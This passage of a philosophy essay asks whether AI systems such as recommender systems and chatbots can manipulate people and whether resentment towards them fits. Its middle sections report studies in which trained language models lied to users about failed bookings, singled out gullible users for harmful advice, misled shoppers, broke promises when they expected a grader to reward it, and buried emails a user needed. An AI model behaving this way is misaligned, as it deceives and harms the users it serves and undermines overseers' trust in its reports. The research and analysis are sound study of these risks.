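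The same paper claims that we can know without experiments that some of these systems are manipulative, because the aim of maximising engagement "crowds out" the aim of revealing reasons. Klenk compares this to the impossibility of intending both to leave a room and to stay in it. The comparison doesn't work, because a site can keep people reading by explaining things to them. The argument supports the weaker claim that a system that only maximises engagement gives no weight to reasons when they would reduce engagement. Many real systems do more than that. Graff notes that social networks probably combine learning algorithms with settings chosen by people, advertisers' preferences and human removal of offensive posts. If a network also moves misleading medical advice down the page even when this loses clicks, reasons have a little influence on what it shows.

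A more basic worry is that a thing without a mind may be neither concerned with reasons nor indifferent to them. An alarm clock's function is to get people out of bed, not to show them why they should get up, so on the functional reading it seems to manipulate its owner. Klenk came to doubt his earlier argument. In a note to his 2022 chapter, he wondered whether machines' inability to care about our reasons makes them manipulative or puts them outside the category. In the 2024 paper he also warns that all generative AI could turn out to be manipulative, which would make it impossible to distinguish good uses from bad ones.

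There he suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to this user. A large difference would be a sign of indifference. This could be useful in practice, since testers could build a second version of a system with that aim and run both. The newspaper would pass, though, because both versions would put up the same articles. So the test seems to measure whether people get good reasons, not whether the system is indifferent to them. That may be the better thing to measure, but it concerns the influence rather than anything like an attitude.

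### Being manipulated by nobody

Klenk's 2022 account of being manipulated offers another solution to the puzzle, because it requires only that an injustice explain the target's behaviour, and an injustice can occur without a culprit. He asks us to imagine that Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Whatever is wrong with Othello's beliefs would seem just as wrong whether or not the cyborg has intentions. This is plausible for the beliefs, but Othello's complaint might change a good deal, because he could no longer say that a friend had betrayed him.

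Klenk argues that there can be injustice without an agent, drawing on Miranda Fricker's work on people who lack the concepts to make sense of their own experience. Her example is women in the 1970s who had no adequate way to describe sexual harassment. People helped bring this about, but no particular person need have sustained it. Klenk also discusses Vasanti, a woman Martha Nussbaum describes, who came to see abuse as a normal part of a woman's life after years in an abusive marriage. He holds that she was manipulated because the injustice explains why she saw it that way. This is close to Wood's interest in ideology, the Marxist idea that a society can lead people to accept their own exploitation.

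Not every injustice in a person's history counts. Klenk borrows David Enoch's example of a hostage locked in a cellar with only a piano, who learns to play and comes to love it. The kidnapping led to her love of the piano, but Klenk says it isn't the relevant explanation, since she would have come to love it in similar circumstances without the injustice. That seems right, but it makes his account hard to apply to recommender systems. He suggests that they violate our entitlement to truth when they lead some people to believe that the 2020 American election was rigged. Someone who believed this because of a recommended video, but would also have believed the video if his brother had sent it, may be like the hostage. We could therefore know that a system manipulated many people without knowing which ones.

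The account also covers things that people wouldn't normally call manipulation. Klenk says that if low underpasses keep some citizens from reaching a public beach, the architecture manipulates them. It would be more natural to say it shuts them out, since they may want to go as much as ever. A mugging victim hands over her wallet because of an injustice, so she should count as manipulated too. Klenk mentions a related case, in which a violation of someone's bodily integrity may make them give in to illegitimate demands, but he doesn't explain why this wouldn't be manipulation.

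The account uses an injustice to identify manipulation, so it can't use the manipulation to explain why the treatment was unjust. Wood's objection to defining manipulation as wrongful applies here too, although he and Klenk agree that manipulation doesn't need a manipulator.

### "Manipulation-like" influence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Nyholm (2022) more cautiously says that technologies exert "manipulation-like" influences. This term lets us hold that manipulation requires a state of mind while admitting that the recommender system in some way resembles a manipulator.

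The table applies these views to four cases. The salesman deliberately frightens a widow into buying an alarm. The recommender system is the imaginary one at Instagram. The chatbot's makers trained it to keep conversations going, and it now answers every goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say, though nobody planned this. The mud forms the arrow on the road sign, and the shop owner has not yet noticed it.

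| Case | Has Baron's mental element? | Is it there because of its effect? (Pepp and colleagues) | Is it indifferent in function? (Klenk) | Does an injustice explain the target's behaviour? (Klenk) | Nyholm's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the widow has a right not to be frightened like this | Manipulation |
| Recommender system | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it violates something users are entitled to | Manipulation-like |
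| Chatbot | No, unless it has aims of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Manipulation-like |
| Streak of mud | No | No | No | No, unless someone unjustly left it there | Neither |

Everyone agrees about the salesman and the mud, but not about the two cases in between. Part of that disagreement is only about how to use a word. If Nyholm agreed with Pepp and colleagues about everything the recommender system does to people, it wouldn't matter much that he added "-like".

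Klenk thinks calling a system manipulative might matter in practice, since it may draw the attention of the public or regulators. That is a reason to define the word carefully, because a definition broad enough to include alarm clocks would be of little use to a regulator. But the label's practical effects don't show whether the system has wronged anyone.

### Whether anyone has been wronged

In Graff's original story, which does not include Brandon's interruption, Alice sees an advertisement for concert tickets after the party photos and ends up buying two. The network's algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements in the evening, after they have seen friends enjoying themselves. If an employee who knew how she felt had arranged the same photos and advertisement by hand, Alice would have seen the same screen, felt the same dissatisfaction and bought the same tickets.

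If the wrong of manipulation lies in the manipulator's attitude, then Alice is wronged in this way when the employee manipulates her, but not when the algorithm does and nobody has the bad attitude. Many people will find this hard to believe. Alice loses just as much in both cases, and it would be strange for her to stop minding on learning that no human had looked at her data.

Jongepier and Wieland (2022), in *Microtargeting people as a mere means*, face the same problem with political advertising. They argue that a party uses voters as mere means if it doesn't care about their consent. They then consider the objection that some ways of treating people are wrong whatever the mindset of those responsible. They can't settle the matter, partly because they disagree with each other about it. They point out that anyone who leaves mindset out has to explain what makes the treatment wrong without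 appealing to what people would agree to.

The best answer for the manipulator-centred view is to accept that nobody has manipulated Alice but hold that she can still have a complaint. A man hit on the head by a tile that falls off a roof is hurt as badly as if someone had thrown it, but only throwing it is assault. The fact that a falling tile can do the same harm doesn't show that assault has nothing to do with intention. The man may have a claim against a landlord who knew the roof was loose, but it would be for neglect, not assault.

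Graff describes what the neglect might be in Alice's case. On Graff's account, online influence is pro tanto wrong if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. Autonomy here includes being able to act for good reasons, and acting for reasons that fit one's wider commitments and plans. The influencer needn't have a bad attitude, and Graff doesn't mind whether we call the result manipulation. However, the account has trouble with small risks. If Brandon knew that Alice was fretting about staying in, his invitation to the concert might predictably affect her judgement, and he could refrain from making it. It would be absurd to call inviting a friend even slightly wrong on those grounds. Graff doesn't claim to offer clear-cut criteria, but the account needs some standard for how much risk is too much.

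With that addition, the answer about the tile lets defenders of the manipulator-centred view say that Alice has been wronged without saying that a machine has a vice. It is less convincing about what the two versions of her evening have in common. The photos and the advertisement are on Alice's screen because this combination works on people in her state, whereas profit has nothing to do with why a tile falls on someone. A better comparison would be a roof that automatically replaced its tiles with whichever kind hit the most passers-by. That wouldn't be assault, but we wouldn't think of it as an ordinary loose roof either. Pepp and colleagues can explain what is peculiar about such a roof in a way that someone who considers only attitudes can't.

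So Alice has a complaint that the lost driver lacks, even if no one meant her any harm. Whether she has been wronged depends on whether someone owed it to her to prevent this. If anyone did, it was most likely the company, since it decided what to reward and could change that. If nobody could have foreseen or prevented the effect, it would be more accurate to say that something bad happened to her than that she was wronged.

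Blame is harder to assign when there is no mind behind the manipulation. Klenk accepts that there may be a "responsibility gap" when people are manipulated but nobody manipulated them, though he adds that the inventors and deployers of a technology should still face questions about their part in it. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* names the algorithm itself as the manipulator but asks companies to take precautions before releasing it. That division is sensible because people can change what an algorithm rewards without first deciding whether it deserves blame.

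## Manipulative dispositions in trained language models

A language model first learns to predict text that people have written, which includes plenty of manipulation. Its developers then train it further by rewarding some answers over others, which changes how it tends to respond. This training may also produce settled tendencies that nobody planned. A tendency to influence people by whatever means work could have the same role in a model as a vice, a motive or indifference has in a human manipulator.

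We can look for a manipulative tendency in a model without deciding whether models have minds. A trait should show up in many situations. A motive should predict what the model would do if circumstances changed. If the model is indifferent to the truth, its answers should stay much the same when the facts change.

### Why approval can reward influence

If a developer trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, it becomes more likely to give answers like those that got a thumbs-up and less likely to give answers like those that got a thumbs-down. Accurate answers often earn a thumbs-up, but users rate how an answer strikes them, and they may not learn for months that it was wrong. A man who asks whether his business plan is sound might give a thumbs-up to a "yes" and a thumbs-down to a list of the plan's faults. The training has no record of whether the plan was sound, so it reinforces whatever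 pleased him. Something like this seems to have happened with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered people too much.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, call this an incentive. They distinguish incentives from intent, covertness and harm, and argue that a definition of manipulation could draw on any of the four. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training, but it may never act on the incentive, perhaps because it never tries a manipulative answer. It has intent, in their sense, only if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this doesn't imply a mind. In 2023 researchers had no agreed way to test for intent. Much of the later work instead measures what models say and how that affects people,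 although one experiment from 2026 comes close to testing for intent.

### Models that pick out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would act on the incentive. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and within a few rounds of training the model told them the booking had gone through.

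In another setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, about a temptation such as taking drugs. The researchers designed some users to be gullible and dependent on the model, so that they gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to give in. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the susceptible users' descriptions no longer said they were gullible.

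This behaviour is selective, like that of an alarm salesman who mentions break-ins only to people on their own. It is also hard to detect, because the manipulative models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The tendency was also difficult to remove. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model began talking users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather.

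Williams and colleagues then let a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when it had to misread the user's situation to do so. In a person, we would call this self-deception. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so the training could also have just distorted the reasoning text, as it did the answers.

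The models were small, and the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce selective manipulation, but not how often it has done so in products.

### An index of indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference directly. They start from Frankfurt's account of bullshit. For each statement they record two things. One is the model's "belief", p, which is the probability it gives to the statement being true when they put it as a multiple-choice question. The other is its claim, y, which is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

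BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here m₁ is the average belief in statements the model claims are true, m₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, s is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims.

Suppose a shopping assistant estimates the probability that each of four televisions has the screen a customer wants as 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it says yes to the first two and no to the others, then m₁ is 0.9, m₀ is 0.1, s is 0.4 and q is 0.5, so r is 1 and the index is 0. If it reverses every answer, r is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar also keeps track of the truth. If it says yes to one likely and one unlikely television and no to the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1.

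If it says yes to all four, the formula is undefined because there are no denials to average. This is a problem because a salesman who says yes to everything is about as indifferent to the truth as anyone can be.

In tests of GPT-4o-mini as a sales assistant or adviser, the index was 0.952, which implies a correlation of only 0.048 in absolute value. (The paper prints the correlation as −0.48, but that would give an index of 0.52, so the decimal point must be misplaced.) This high score doesn't necessarily count against the model, because the calculation used only cases in which the product had a known fault. An honest model that admitted nearly every fault could also score close to 1, because its beliefs and claims would vary too little to correlate.

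Comparing models before and after training on human approval is more informative. In a simulated shop that sold products with and without the desired feature, the index rose by 0.285 after this training. When its information indicated that a product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Its measured beliefs had not become confused to the same degree, so the training had mainly weakened the link between what the model represented as true and what it told customers.

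This is indifference to truth, whereas Klenk's manipulator is indifferent to whether the target sees reasons. Either can occur without the other. Liang and colleagues also studied paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as describing a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its risks. Paltering became more common after training, and its harm to shoppers' decisions nearly doubled. But a model that only ever paltered could score 0 on the index, because everything it said would match its beliefs.

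### Testing a motive

Anna and Brian, the two financial advisers, say the same words to Helen. We can tell them apart only by asking what they would have said in other circumstances. The same difficulty arises with models. One model might aim to do what its developers intend, and another to get high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers. The two will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

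Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how an AI system responds, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

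The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the later version's honesty depended much more than the earlier version's on what it had learned about the grader.

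Klenk uses this kind of counterfactual to define indifference, and it is better evidence of a motive than the model's written reasoning. It also fits Carroll and colleagues' idea of intent fairly well. But it doesn't show whether approval is the model's final aim or a means to something else. The researchers also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given range of situations, "not as a global binary trait".

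Most of the tests also concerned code, and none measured whether a model would frighten or flatter a customer. A similar design could test for that. Researchers could teach one copy of a sales assistant that its grader rewards keeping customers well informed, and another copy that its grader rewards sales. If only the second copy told lonely widows about break-ins, that would be good evidence that it did so because of what it had learned about its grader.

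### Manipulation tests of 2026 models

Three evaluations from 2026 tested for manipulation itself, in models much closer to those people use. Their conclusions differ on whether some models are simply more manipulative than others.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. Others read cards that favoured one side. In the policy discussions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when its instructions told it to use such techniques, and 8.8% did when they told it only to argue for its side and not to deceive anyone.

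The second figure is more interesting because nobody had asked the model to use those techniques. But the researchers had still given it a hidden goal, so the figure isn't a rate of spontaneous manipulation. Some of the replies may also have been innocent. A warning about a dangerous policy appeals to fear, but on Noggle's 1996 account it is manipulative only if the speaker thinks the fear is out of proportion. The extra techniques also had little effect in the policy discussions, where the two groups who talked to the model didn't differ significantly in how often they changed their minds.

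*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, including emotional support, shopping and life planning. In each, the model received an objective hidden from the user, then talked for four turns with a simulated user who had particular vulnerabilities. Another model scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other nine.

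Those four are also among the most capable models in the comparison, so manipulation may be related to ability, though GPT-5.4 is about as capable and scored lower. A high score doesn't prove that a model harms people, because GPT-4o simulated every user and also did the scoring, and it may be easier to manipulate than a person, or more likely to rate behaviour as manipulative.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the conclusion we might draw from *CogManip* alone, that some models have a manipulative disposition. The study tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 13,590 scenarios in six quite different settings. In one the model sold products with known defects, in another it argued the false side of a debate before a jury, and in a third it divided tokens with a rival by stating how much it valued them.

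Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five settings and compared the rankings. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean that the order was always the same, so a model's place in one setting barely predicted its place in another. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least when selling. They conclude that manipulation isn't a stable trait of a model.

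A questionnaire on Machiavellianism can't provide this sort of check, but the conclusion seems a little too strong. With six models, any one comparison of rankings is very noisy. The settings also measure different things. The debate score records how far the jury moved, which depends partly on skill, and another setting counts how little a model contributes to a common fund, which is selfish but not necessarily manipulative. Finally, the rankings come from the condition in which the instructions openly permitted manipulation, and a model's response to that permission may reveal little about what it does when manipulation isn't explicitly permitted.

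The models also showed some consistency. In a sixth setting, hidden instructions pressed the model to bury certain emails that its user needed to see. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried them, even with explicit permission, while Llama 3.3 70B buried about a fifth of them even when its instructions forbade it.

The study also varied how much a model needed to manipulate to succeed. In the sales setting, for example, an honest seller could do well with a good product but not with a defective one, and models misled buyers more when the product was worse. This matters for Baron's account of the vice, because whether someone is too ready to manipulate depends on their other options. A model that misleads buyers about a good product more plausibly has the vice than one that does so only when honesty would lose the sale, though neither would be behaving well.

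### Steering a trait

Researchers can also study a language model's tendencies by examining its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text as the model processes it. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used a method from Anthropic's work on "persona vectors" to look for traits in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. To find a direction for manipulation, for example, they prompted the model to be manipulative, prompted it not to be, and subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model answers new questions should make its answers more manipulative.

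They did this for 50 behaviours. For a group that included manipulation, deception and Machiavellianism, the average trait score was 71.3 out of 100 with steering and 69.4 when they told the model to behave that way. For impersonating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for instructions. They infer that steering works on dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. Steering also made answers much less coherent. Across all the behaviours, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and stronger steering eventually weakened the trait as well.

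So the model contains something that researchers can amplify to produce more manipulative text, but this doesn't show that the model is manipulative without steering. A novelist who can write Iago's lines on demand must have some grasp of how Iago would talk, but we don't conclude that she treats her friends that way. Anthropic describes a similar distinction in research on several open models, which places the helpful assistant in a space of many characters that a model can play. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) adds that the effects of steering can carry over unevenly from one prompt to another.

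There is better evidence that a trained tendency can spread as a character trait would. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) draws on Beck's model of human thinking, in which one deep belief underlies many reactions. For example, someone who believes he is unlovable may take an unanswered message as a rejection and then stop ringing his friends. The researchers trained ten language models only on the immediate reactions that stem from one such belief. The language models' choices then shifted towards the same belief at every other level measured, although two parts of Beck's model did not carry over.

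### Character, rule or effect

Developers now mention manipulation, or something close to it, in their model cards and behaviour specifications. Akbulut and colleagues cite documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, and their own work underlies the manipulation results in Google's model card for Gemini 3. A standard against manipulation can describe a character for the model, set rules about techniques, or forbid certain effects. Klenk points out that designers who start from different definitions of manipulation will probably build different products.

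DeepMind's approach combines several of these. Under its definition, a manipulator "deliberately" gets round a person's capacity to reason, which sounds like a claim about attitude. But its tests count eight techniques and record whether people change their beliefs or behaviour, so in practice they check rules and effects.

The European Union's AI Act depends more heavily on effects. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause significant harm or are likely to. Klenk imagines a health assistant that tells a user she should be ashamed of the meal she has ordered. If she laughed and ate it, a standard based on harmful effects would give little reason to object to the message, even though it was manipulative.

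A rule against shaming people would prohibit that message. The weakness of rules is that a model can learn in training to manipulate people in ways the rules don't prohibit, as happened when the veto on lying about bookings led a model to talk users out of travelling.

Describing a character might work better, since a well-trained disposition should cover techniques that nobody thought to list. The study based on Beck's model gives some reason to hope that this kind of training generalises. But Højmark and colleagues' results raise the worry that a model might display the character only where it expects a grader to reward it. To check, a developer would have to vary what the model believes about its grader and see whether it still displays the good character.

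### Whether a disposition is enough for a vice

We could say that a model has a functional vice if it has a lasting disposition that affects its behaviour as a vice affects a person's, whether or not the model feels anything. A model with a manipulative vice of this kind would respond to people's weaknesses, favour whatever influence succeeds, and find new methods when the old ones fail. The models that Williams and colleagues trained are good candidates. They singled out susceptible users and changed tactics when a veto blocked their first one, and their harmful behaviour often carried over to settings where they had not had that training.

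Critics can accept all of this and still see only patterns of output. For Aristotle, a vice involves choosing badly, and a person with a vice cares about the wrong things. Zaman and colleagues deliberately treat manipulation as a property of models' outputs and make no claims about intentions. It would be odd to call a satnav sly because it had learned to route drivers past certain shops, even though it too would have a lasting disposition that influences people.

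The comparison with the satnav is fair for a model that always flatters, but less fair for one whose behaviour changes with what it has learned about its grader. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested kept or broke its promise depending on which would be rewarded. That pattern is much of what we look for when we attribute a motive to a person, so something in the model functioned as a motive, at least on those tasks. These experiments can't settle whether the model also cared about anything.

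The evidence supports a weaker conclusion about the models that people use. Many of them will manipulate when given a hidden goal, permission to manipulate or a bad product to sell, and some manipulate much more than others in the same setting. These conditional tendencies don't yet justify calling any of those models manipulative in the way we would call a person manipulative.

Even if a model clearly had a functional vice, the vice would matter mainly for how far to trust the model's next message. The same is true of the father who hinted that his daughter's healthy grandmother might die soon. A user is in a worse position to judge this than the daughter, who has known her father all her life, because the user may have seen the model behave well only in conversations where it had nothing to gain by behaving badly.

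## Whether resentment fits a manipulative AI system

People who find out that someone has manipulated them usually resent him as well as trusting him less. Suppose Priya, who has an exam in the morning, says goodnight to a companion chatbot, and it replies, "I want to tell you one more thing." She stays up until two and does badly in the exam. When she learns that the chatbot answers most goodbyes like this, she is furious with it. Her anger would make sense if a flatmate had kept her up with the same trick, but it is less clear that it makes sense to resent a chatbot.

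### Good will, ill will and the objective attitude

Most discussions of resentment start from *Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 lecture by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson. Strawson points out how much we mind about other people's attitudes towards us, apart from what they do to us. If a man treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she won't resent him in the same way.

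Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes. They respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show us, which philosophers now call quality of will. Sometimes, as with a deliberate snub, the other person's attitude is most or all of the injury. That may be why a daughter can resent her father for trying to frighten her into coming home, even if she saw through him and stayed away.

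An excuse removes resentment by showing that the person didn't lack good will. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, gives the example of an airline passenger who spills a drink on the woman next to him because of turbulence. She has no reason to resent him, but she would have one if he had caught her eye, smirked and poured it over her.

We often stop expecting the usual regard altogether from small children and people with severe mental illness. Strawson says we then take the objective attitude, which Baron borrowed to describe the arrogant supervisor, and see them as people "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude leaves room for fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not for resentment or gratitude. We can fight, talk to and even negotiate with someone we see this way, but we can't quarrel with him and can only pretend to reason with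 him.

We can also take this attitude towards ordinary adults, for example as relief from a difficult relationship, though Strawson thinks we usually can't keep it up for long.

Many manipulators take the same attitude towards their targets. The alarm salesman treats the widow as someone to manage while pretending to reason with her. But a manipulator may also have reactive attitudes. Iago resents Othello for promoting Cassio over him, and he still manages Othello. This is compatible with Strawson's view that the two attitudes are opposed but don't entirely exclude each other.

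### Fitting resentment and useful resentment

An emotion is fitting when its object gives us the right sort of reason to feel it. Fear fits a charging bull but not a moth. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) say that when a baby spills juice on a rug, frustration is appropriate but resentment isn't, because a baby can't reason about whether it ought to do such things.

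Whether resentment is fitting does not depend on whether it does any good. A widow who finds letters proving that her late husband tricked her out of a career may fittingly resent him, although it only makes her miserable. A smoker who learns to resent his cigarettes may find it easier to quit, but his resentment is not fitting, because cigarettes cannot bear him ill will.

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that blaming AI systems can be useful even if they don't deserve it. When a self-driving car puts speed before the safety of pedestrians, blaming it lets people protest, show which standards they hold, and start a conversation about what such cars should do. Some future systems might also learn from the blame. They add that blame probably can't harm an AI system, so blaming one that isn't blameworthy isn't unfair to it. They accept that blaming the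 system could let the designer or the company off too easily.

This is a good reason to allow Priya to shout at her chatbot, especially if it helps her delete the app, but it doesn't show that her resentment fits. The fact that she feels resentment doesn't show that either. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites Kate Manne's point that reactive attitudes often reflect imbalances of power rather than moral wrongs, and keep vulnerable people in their place. A boss may resent a secretary for declining to make the coffee, though the secretary has done nothing wrong.

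### The argument that resentment never fits an AI system

The argument against resenting AI systems goes roughly as follows:

1. Resentment fits only something that has shown us ill will or too little regard.
2. Nothing can show us too little regard unless it is capable of regard.
3. Resentment also demands better treatment, so it fits only something that can understand that demand and answer for what it did.
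4. AI systems aren't capable of regard and can't answer for what they do.
5. So resentment never fits an AI system.

Tollon defends a similar view about the AI systems of 2022. He allows that it can be reasonable to feel angry with a phone that crashes just as you are about to buy shoes, since the phone has frustrated a goal. But resentment also involves a wish to get back at someone, and it would be absurd to take revenge on a phone. Tollon thinks the same is true of AI systems because they can't weigh people's interests or take the perspective of someone they have harmed.

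Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models. On this view, only something that can commit itself to a course of action and take the action as its own can be morally responsible. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks a model's words get their meaning from people in the same way. A model may give different answers to the same question, but Keshet doesn't count this as choice, because the answers vary only as a result of the model picking words partly at random.

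It is hard to deny that resentment responds to ill will or too little regard, and too little regard doesn't require a plan to harm anyone. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023), in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, argue that someone who forgets his best friend's birthday because he doesn't care enough is blameworthy, even though he didn't forget on purpose. So Priya needn't show that her chatbot meant to harm her, provided that it can care too little.

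That proviso matters because a streak of mud on a road sign also lacks concern for drivers. Gunnemyr and Touborg mention Gunnar Björnsson's suggestion that poor quality of will means caring less than is required. This explains how the forgetful friend differs from the mud, since he, unlike the mud, is required to care, because of the friendship. It also supports the claim that only something capable of regard can show too little of it. Defenders of resentment towards AI therefore do better to argue that some systems have regard, or something close enough to it.

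### Whether a system can have regard for people

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) compares a taxi driver with a self-driving taxi. Travis, the driver, cares only about profit. On a dark night, he finds a man lying in a narrow lane and runs him over, because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Tesber, the self-driving taxi, has learned to maximise profit. It registers the same facts, infers that running the man over is the most efficient option, and runs him over.

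Travis is plainly blameworthy. If this is because he wants profit and has no desire to do what is right, Tesber seems blameworthy too, as long as it can want things. Altehenger and colleagues argue that it can, on most leading theories of desire. On the simplest theory, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one represents as likely to bring it about. On another, it means having a learning system that treats signs of the thing as a reward. A theory that ties desire to feelings gives less support to the claim that Tesber can have desires, but Altehenger and colleagues think it doesn't rule this out, since nobody knows which physical systems can have feelings.

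These theories may have different implications for Priya's chatbot. A language model can learn from rewards during training and then stop learning from them before it talks to her. The reward theory would then seem to imply that during training the chatbot wanted people to stay, but that it no longer does, even though its behaviour has not changed. The simpler theory allows that it still wants her to stay, if it represents its message as a way of keeping her there.

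Even if the argument about Tesber succeeds, it doesn't justify resentment. Altehenger and colleagues defend only blame that consists of judging an agent badly and disapproving of what it did. We might blame Tesber in this way, by calling it ruthless, without being angry with it. Similarly, people sometimes despise psychopaths without expecting them to see what they have done wrong.

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, treat resentment as a response to someone who violates our demand for good will. They look for good will in how a decision-maker weighs its errors. The more weight it gives to avoiding a certain kind of error, the more evidence it requires before risking one. On their view, a decision-maker that applies different thresholds of evidence to different groups shows more concern for some people than for others.

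We can adapt this to manipulation. Suppose a companion app sends a needy message only if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss. Let p be the probability that the message will distress the user, G the value the app assigns to keeping a user who isn't distressed, and L the cost it assigns to distressing one. It sends the message when

(1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

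If L is nine times G for paying subscribers, the app sends them the message only when the risk of distress is below 10%. If L equals G for people on the free version, the app sends them the message whenever the risk is below 50%. Someone on the free version could fairly complain that the app gives her distress less weight than a subscriber's.

According to Altehenger and colleagues, Babic and Johnson King think it can be appropriate to resent an algorithm for this. One difficulty is that unequal thresholds reveal only unequal concern. An app that accepted a 50% risk for everybody would be fairer, but subscribers would have more to complain about than before. Another difficulty is that somebody may have chosen the values of G and L. The thresholds would then show how much that person cares about users, and it would be odd to resent the algorithm.

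The second difficulty is less serious when a system learns its own thresholds. For instance, Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out gullible users without being told to. The model may have given less weight to some people's welfare, or it may have given no weight to anyone's welfare and treated people differently only because they rewarded different answers. The second explanation seems more likely, and it sounds closer to no regard than to low regard.

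Keshet would deny that there is any regard here, but part of the argument relies on the outdated claim that models don't sample answers during training. They don't while learning to predict text, but developers also train them by sampling answers and rewarding some of them, which is how Williams and colleagues' models became manipulative. Describing a model as a calculation of probabilities also doesn't show that it lacks regard. Describing a person's brain as cells firing would leave out her commitments without showing that she has none.

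Keshet's point about taking an action as one's own is stronger. A model can output "I shouldn't have done that", but it would probably have learned to do so whether or not anything in it corresponded to taking the action as its own.

Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that reactive attitudes could fit a sufficiently sophisticated AI system even if it lacked consciousness. That may be true of some possible system, but to apply it to Priya's chatbot, we would need to know which functions matter and whether the chatbot has them. De Mesel, in *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, shows that Strawson later set a higher standard for responsibility, which included knowledge and the ability to do otherwise. Even a chatbot with some sort of regard for people might not meet that standard.

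### Whether a system can answer a complaint

The widow's late husband can't answer her complaint, but he could have understood it while he was alive. Resentment seems to presuppose at least that much, because it is partly a demand that the other person recognise what he did.

Tollon thought that AI systems could offer only technical explanations of their behaviour, not justifications. That no longer seems true of what they say. If Priya complains, a chatbot can discuss her exam, acknowledge that its message was unfair and apologise. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* suggests why this might mislead us. We have always judged whether people are responsible partly by asking for their reasons, and language models are good at producing reasons whether or not they are responsible for anything.

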